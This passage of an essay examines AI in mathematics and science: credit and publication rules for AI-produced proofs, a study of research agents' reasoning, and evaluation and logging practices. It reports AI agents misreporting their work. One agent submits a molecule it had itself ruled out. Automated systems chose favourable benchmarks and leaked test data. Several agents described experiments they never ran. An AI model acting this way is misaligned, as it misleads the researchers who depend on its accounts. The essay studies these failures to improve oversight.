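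His practical rule is that authors should not publish a result unless they can show that they could give a clear, expert-level talk on it. Under this rule, a proof that no human can explain is incomplete even if a computer has verified it. The rule would have kept the Riemann proof out of the journals in November. That seems wrong if publishing means recording what people know, since number theorists were entitled to use the theorem at once. The rule is much more reasonable as a rule for giving credit. A public register could list the theorem as proved while journals and prize committees waited for someone to explain it.

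In *The fall of the theorem economy*, David Bessis (2026), who left mathematics to found a machine-learning company, argues that theorems stood in for the real product of mathematics, the understanding that produced them. Theorems earned the credit because they were easy to count, while by the profession's unwritten rules, he says, definitions are "worth zero points". He considers one theorem in an unpublished paper his second-best result, yet it was easy to prove. The hard part was sensing that something like it should be true and finding definitions that made it easy to state. He later used one of those definitions to settle a well-known conjecture, and the conjecture made his reputation.

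We can't tell from one career how often definitions are the hard part of research, and Bessis says himself that they aren't always. Theorems are also useful in themselves to an engineer or a cryptographer who needs to know whether something is true. But his argument explains why the October release unsettled people who did not doubt the proofs. If a theorem no longer implies that somebody understands something new, counting theorems no longer measures the understanding that mathematicians wanted from each other. In September, 25 Fields medallists had started a declaration making a similar point, that solving problems is a proxy for "conceptual understanding and insight".

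Filippo Nuccio, who helps maintain Mathlib, argues in Proofs and Prompts' *Formalisation as a concrete manifestation of mathematical understanding* (2026) that formalising mathematics deepens understanding and produces work whose content is that understanding. His argument fits a person who spends months deciding how to define something in Lean, but it applies less well to code that a model wrote in three hours and no one has read.

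### New rules for authors

The Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics, published in June 2026, tried to settle who is responsible for such work. It grew out of a workshop in the Netherlands, and the International Mathematical Union has endorsed it. Its 23 recommendations to mathematicians include disclosing the tools they used, making their papers easier to review and putting effort into crediting earlier ideas. It also holds that credit and responsibility belong to humans, not automated systems. OpenAI listed the author of each October paper simply as "OpenAI", a choice that Friedman calls highly unusual and that leaves readers with no named person to ask about a step in a proof.

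In late September, an advisory group based at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton recommended that AI companies publish through established academic channels, name the model, disclose prompts and computing costs, and not use mathematics to market their models. 杨 (2026) summarises this advice in *OpenAI一次性公开377项AI数学成果*, a Chinese news report that counts 377 results in OpenAI's release. OpenAI consulted the group and followed some of the advice. It disclosed its average computing cost and the number of problems it had tried, but it published on GitHub, a code-sharing site.

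Theoretical computer scientists went further and changed the submission rules for the 2027 edition of STOC, a leading conference in the field. The programme committee limits each author to five submissions, makes submissions public under the authors' names, and requires a video in which an author explains the work. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies*, the committee says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors and reviewers may still use AI. The two previous editions drew about 800 submissions, and the public list for 2027 showed 1,665 in November. The limit evidently did not keep the total down, so the videos may matter more, although an author could read out a script written by a model.

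Live questions are harder to prepare for. Lance Fortnow's *How Will We Judge?* describes a proposal by a group of theory faculty that hiring committees consider any of a candidate's earlier works plus at most three from July 2026 onwards, and test how well the candidate understands them. A committee could ask, for instance, which step of a proof would fail without one of its assumptions. A candidate who had only checked that Lean accepted the proof would probably struggle to answer.

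## Research agents whose results and reasoning come apart

The proof assistant Lean can check a formal proof regardless of how its author explains it, but most sciences have no comparable tool. When an AI agent chooses its own experiments and interprets the results, people may have little basis for judging its answer except the agent's own account of how it got there.

Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, examined both AI agents' answers and their accounts of how they reached them. They built the agents from three language models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and gpt-oss-120b, and ran them more than 25,000 times. Each model worked in two software set-ups. In ReAct, it wrote a thought before each action, and in the other it called its tools through a structured interface.

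The tasks came from eight domains. Some mainly required agents to carry out a procedure, such as simulating a material, building a model of a catalyst's surface, training a predictive model or operating an atomic force microscope. Planning a chemical synthesis required more strategy. In the other three domains, agents had to infer the structure of a molecule, the metal ions in a solution or the layout of a circuit.

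### Scoring the answers and coding the reasoning

The team scored answers automatically. For example, an agent identifying ions got one point for the exact list and zero for anything else. With ReAct, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 100% at building surfaces, 42% on the easier molecules and 28% on the hardest ion problems. GPT-4o scored 87%, 2% and 0% on the same tasks. The choice of set-up accounted for only 1.5% of the variation in success that the team's statistical model explained, while differences in the models' reasoning ability accounted for 41.4%.

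To study the reasoning, the team had a language model label each step in a sample of ReAct runs by what the agent was doing, such as stating a hypothesis, running a test, receiving evidence, interpreting it or committing to an answer. It then drew arrows between related steps. In a disciplined inquiry, arrows lead from a hypothesis to a test, from the test to its result, and from the result to a judgement or a revised hypothesis. If a hypothesis has no arrow to a test, the agent never tested it, and if a result has no arrow leading onwards, the agent ignored it.

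| What happened in the run | All runs | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent ignored a result | 68% | 81% | 77% | 35% |
| It left a hypothesis untested | 53% | 48% | 44% | 72% |
| It never revised a hypothesis | 71% | 57% | 78% | 82% |
| It revised a hypothesis because of contrary evidence | 26% | 41% | 21% | 13% |
| It tested one hypothesis in several independent ways | 7% | 13% | 2% | 6% |

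The 68% is the share of runs in which the agent ignored at least one result, not the share of results it ignored. If an agent collects 15 results and has a 93% chance of using each one, it will still ignore at least one in about 66% of runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made more tool calls than the other models, which may explain why it had the highest rate of ignored evidence as well as the best scores. Never revising a hypothesis is also not a fault if the first one was right. It is more worrying that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o each left a contradiction unresolved in almost a quarter of their runs.

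The labelling also has weaknesses. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the runs, including some of its own. Three experts reviewed 25 runs and agreed with 95.7% of its labels and arrows, but this is weaker evidence about arrows it failed to draw, which affect the figure for ignored evidence. It was instructed to leave out any arrow it was unsure of. It also read each run in windows of 20 messages, so it may have missed cases where an agent used a result much later. The paper is also inconsistent about how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 revised a hypothesis because of contrary evidence, giving 41% in a table and 4% in the appendix. Such revision was far from routine by either figure, but the exact rates are uncertain.

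These were also not the best agents available by late 2026, since the GPT-4o version dates from August 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from September 2025. The agents were limited to 20 to 40 model calls per task and had no memory of earlier tasks. When a run grew too long, the software cut earlier tool results to 100 characters, so an agent may sometimes have ignored evidence because it could no longer read it.

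### An answer the agent had already ruled out

In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to identify a molecule from its spectra. It proposed an isopropyl ester, a compound with two identical CH₃ groups attached to one carbon, and used a tool to predict the ester's spectrum. The predicted spectrum had a signal from the six hydrogens in those groups. The measured spectrum had a signal in almost the same place, but from only three hydrogens. The agent noticed the mismatch and wrote, "So this isn't isopropyl ester".

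The agent then submitted the isopropyl ester as its final answer, explaining that simulations are approximations and can contain errors. It listed as key evidence another measured signal, which was split into four peaks. In simple cases, a hydrogen's signal has one more peak than the number of neighbouring hydrogens, so four peaks mean three neighbours. The hydrogen in the middle of an isopropyl group has six neighbours and should give seven peaks, so the signal counted against the agent's answer.

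DENDRAL, a program that Edward Feigenbaum, Joshua Lederberg and Carl Djerassi developed from 1965, worked on the same kind of problem. It generated possible structures for a molecule, compared each with the measured masses of the molecule's fragments, and eliminated those that did not fit. People had written its rules explicitly, so a chemist who doubted an answer could find the rule that had eliminated a rival. A faulty rule would still have produced wrong answers, but someone could have found and corrected it. The agent with the ester had no rule that kept a rejected candidate out of its final answer.

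The measurements rule out the ester, so scoring the final answer would have caught this mistake, but it would not catch bad reasoning behind a right answer. *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, describes agents that tried to rediscover a known way of telling particles apart in a simulated detector. In 4 of 20 attempts with the main model, and 4 of 8 with two other models, the agents got results that looked right, but their reasoning was incorrect and failed when conditions changed.

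### When the reasoning is part of the evidence

Kevin Jablonka, a co-author of the April study, told Science News, in *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?*, that in science you typically can't trust a result unless you also trust the process behind it. That is too strict for results that people can check directly. If an agent finds two factors of a large number, one multiplication shows whether they are correct, and the only harm from bad reasoning is wasted time. Similarly, Kekulé's dream was no argument against his structure for benzene, because the structure could be tested. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, notes that checking a candidate takes almost no time or money in mathematics and program search, while each biomedical test is slow, expensive and only partly informative.

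Jablonka's rule makes more sense when nobody can check the answer soon. Suppose an agent identifies 40% of molecules correctly, about the rate Claude Sonnet 4.5 achieved, and leaves a contradiction unresolved in 10% of its correct runs and 40% of its incorrect ones. An answer with an unresolved contradiction has a 14% chance of being right, while one without has a 50% chance. Someone who knew only the agent's score would give either answer a 40% chance of being right.

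A score can also overstate how well an agent will do on new problems. Suppose an agent gets 80 of 100 test problems right, 60 by sound reasoning and 20 by a shortcut that happens to work on that test. On 100 new problems where the shortcut fails, it would get only about 60 right. Reading the agent's reasoning might reveal the shortcut in advance. A record of success has the same limitation when astronomers use it to justify trust in an imaging method.

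One objection is that an agent's written reasoning may not be what produced its answer. *Research with AI Agents* (2026) cites experiments in which language models followed social biases without mentioning them in their reasoning, and adds that the written reasoning is usually too long for people to review. Tidy reasoning is therefore weak evidence that an answer is right, but an unresolved contradiction is stronger evidence that the answer is wrong, because the measured spectrum conflicts with the ester regardless of why the agent submitted it.

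The written steps seem to have some influence on how well agents do. Ríos-García and colleagues had some agents continue from partway through a recorded run, with its earlier reasoning and actions in their history. When the agents were given nearly all of a failed run, success in identifying molecules and ions fell to 12% or less. Giving them only the first one or two steps of a successful run did not help on those tasks. The recorded actions and tool results may have mattered as much as the reasoning, so the experiment does not show that agents generally report their reasons truthfully.

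### Checking the experiments instead

Evaluators can avoid part of this problem by examining what an agent did. Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanist*, tested a system of agents that investigates how AI models work internally. They chose 16 recent papers in that field and gave the system only the claim to be tested, without the paper or its code. The agents had to design and run their own experiments. The judges then scored the work on four sets of criteria:

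| Area | Examples of what the judges checked | Mechanist's score from human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Use of data | Was there enough data, and did the test data stay separate from the training data? | 87.2% |
| Design | Did the experiment have proper controls, and did causal claims rest on real interventions? | 83.3% |
| Execution | Did the agents use the specified data and models, and did their conclusions match the numbers? | 92.2% |
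| Analysis | Did every reported result come from an experiment that the agents had really run? | 86.5% |

Mechanist scored roughly 9 to 13 points higher than Claude Code, a general-purpose programming agent, and 31 to 38 points higher than AI Scientist, an earlier system. The criteria revealed differences that a right-or-wrong score could miss. In one experiment, Claude Code replaced the required method with another. It also set the strength of an intervention without testing alternatives, whereas Mechanist chose the strength using separate data.

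All five judges, three human experts and two AI models (Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol), ranked Mechanist first overall. The human experts put it first in all nine research topics, but it led in only five by the AI scores. Wang and colleagues suggest that the experts were better at spotting subtle errors of method. The team that built Mechanist chose the papers and the criteria, so a repeat by an outside group would be valuable. Claude Opus 5 also comes from the same family as the models behind Claude Code and Mechanist's case studies.

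A score of 87% measures how well the work met the criteria, not how likely a finding is to be true. One criterion was whether the interpretation agreed with the original paper or plausibly explained any difference. Judges of a new claim would have no original paper to compare it with, though they could still check the controls and records.

AI judges may be less reliable at deciding which ideas deserve attention. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026) reports a survey in which 6,749 scientists rated AI-generated ideas based on their own papers. Automated evaluators agreed only weakly with the scientists. A model trained on the scientists' ratings did better, but such a model may also learn their tendency to favour ideas that resemble their own.

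### Observability, attribution and reproducibility

In the ICML position paper, Mo argues that research by agents has to meet three requirements. One is observability, which means people can see what happened. This requires software that records an agent's prompts, actions and outputs as it works. Mo cites a 2025 study by Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, who found that two automated research systems had faults such as choosing favourable benchmarks and letting test data leak into training. Readers could easily miss these faults in the finished papers, and the researchers needed the logs and code to detect them.

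Attribution means that a named person is responsible for checking each contribution an agent makes. Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, similarly argues that scientists who use agents must supervise the agents' work, disclose it and answer questions about it. Pennock's reason is that nobody can hold agents morally responsible, so they cannot be authors.

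To make their work reproducible, researchers have to report the exact model, prompts and settings, and to repeat any runs whose results vary. One good run is not enough, because in the April study, an agent's chance of succeeding in all four to six attempts at the molecule and ion problems was below 5%.

People can't read every log, so Mo proposes automatic checks on everything, human inspection of random samples, and full review of the most important claims. Random samples can miss errors. In Mo's example, an agent suggests 10,000 compounds, and 1% of the suggestions rest on quirks in the data. Someone who inspects 100 at random has about a 37% chance of seeing none of the bad ones. Mo also warns that if AI checks AI, someone still has to check the checker. But some simple checks don't need AI. For example, an ordinary program can confirm that a number in a paper matches the number in an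 output file.

*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a large experiment that year using records of this kind. Agents from 35 laboratories shared their studies for twelve weeks and kept a ledger linking 1.92 million reported numbers to their source files. Of the 62 agents in the laboratory that started the project, 20 openly corrected their own claims before publishing them. That is a better sign than the April study's revision rates, though the two measures are not directly comparable. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) reports that the research was rigorous but that the agents still needed human guidance.

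Another recent test went much worse. Le Fil IA's *Neuf agents d'IA testés en recherche autonome sur des questions ouvertes* (2026), an AI-written summary of a news article, reports that nine agents submitted 135 papers on open questions from US national laboratories. None of the papers met all the experts' requirements, including those by GPT-6 Astra, which did best, and 114 failed an integrity check. Several agents described experiments they never ran. A reader might find nothing wrong with the logic of such a paper, but could discover that the experiment was missing by checking a log of what the agent ran.

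Human research often fails checks too. Mo notes that when psychologists repeated published studies in 2015, only 36% gave statistically significant results again. Ríos-García and colleagues tested only AI agents, so we can't tell from their rates whether chemists would have handled the evidence better. Researchers could make that comparison by giving chemists the same problems and coding their notes in the same way, though people may leave more of their reasoning unwritten.
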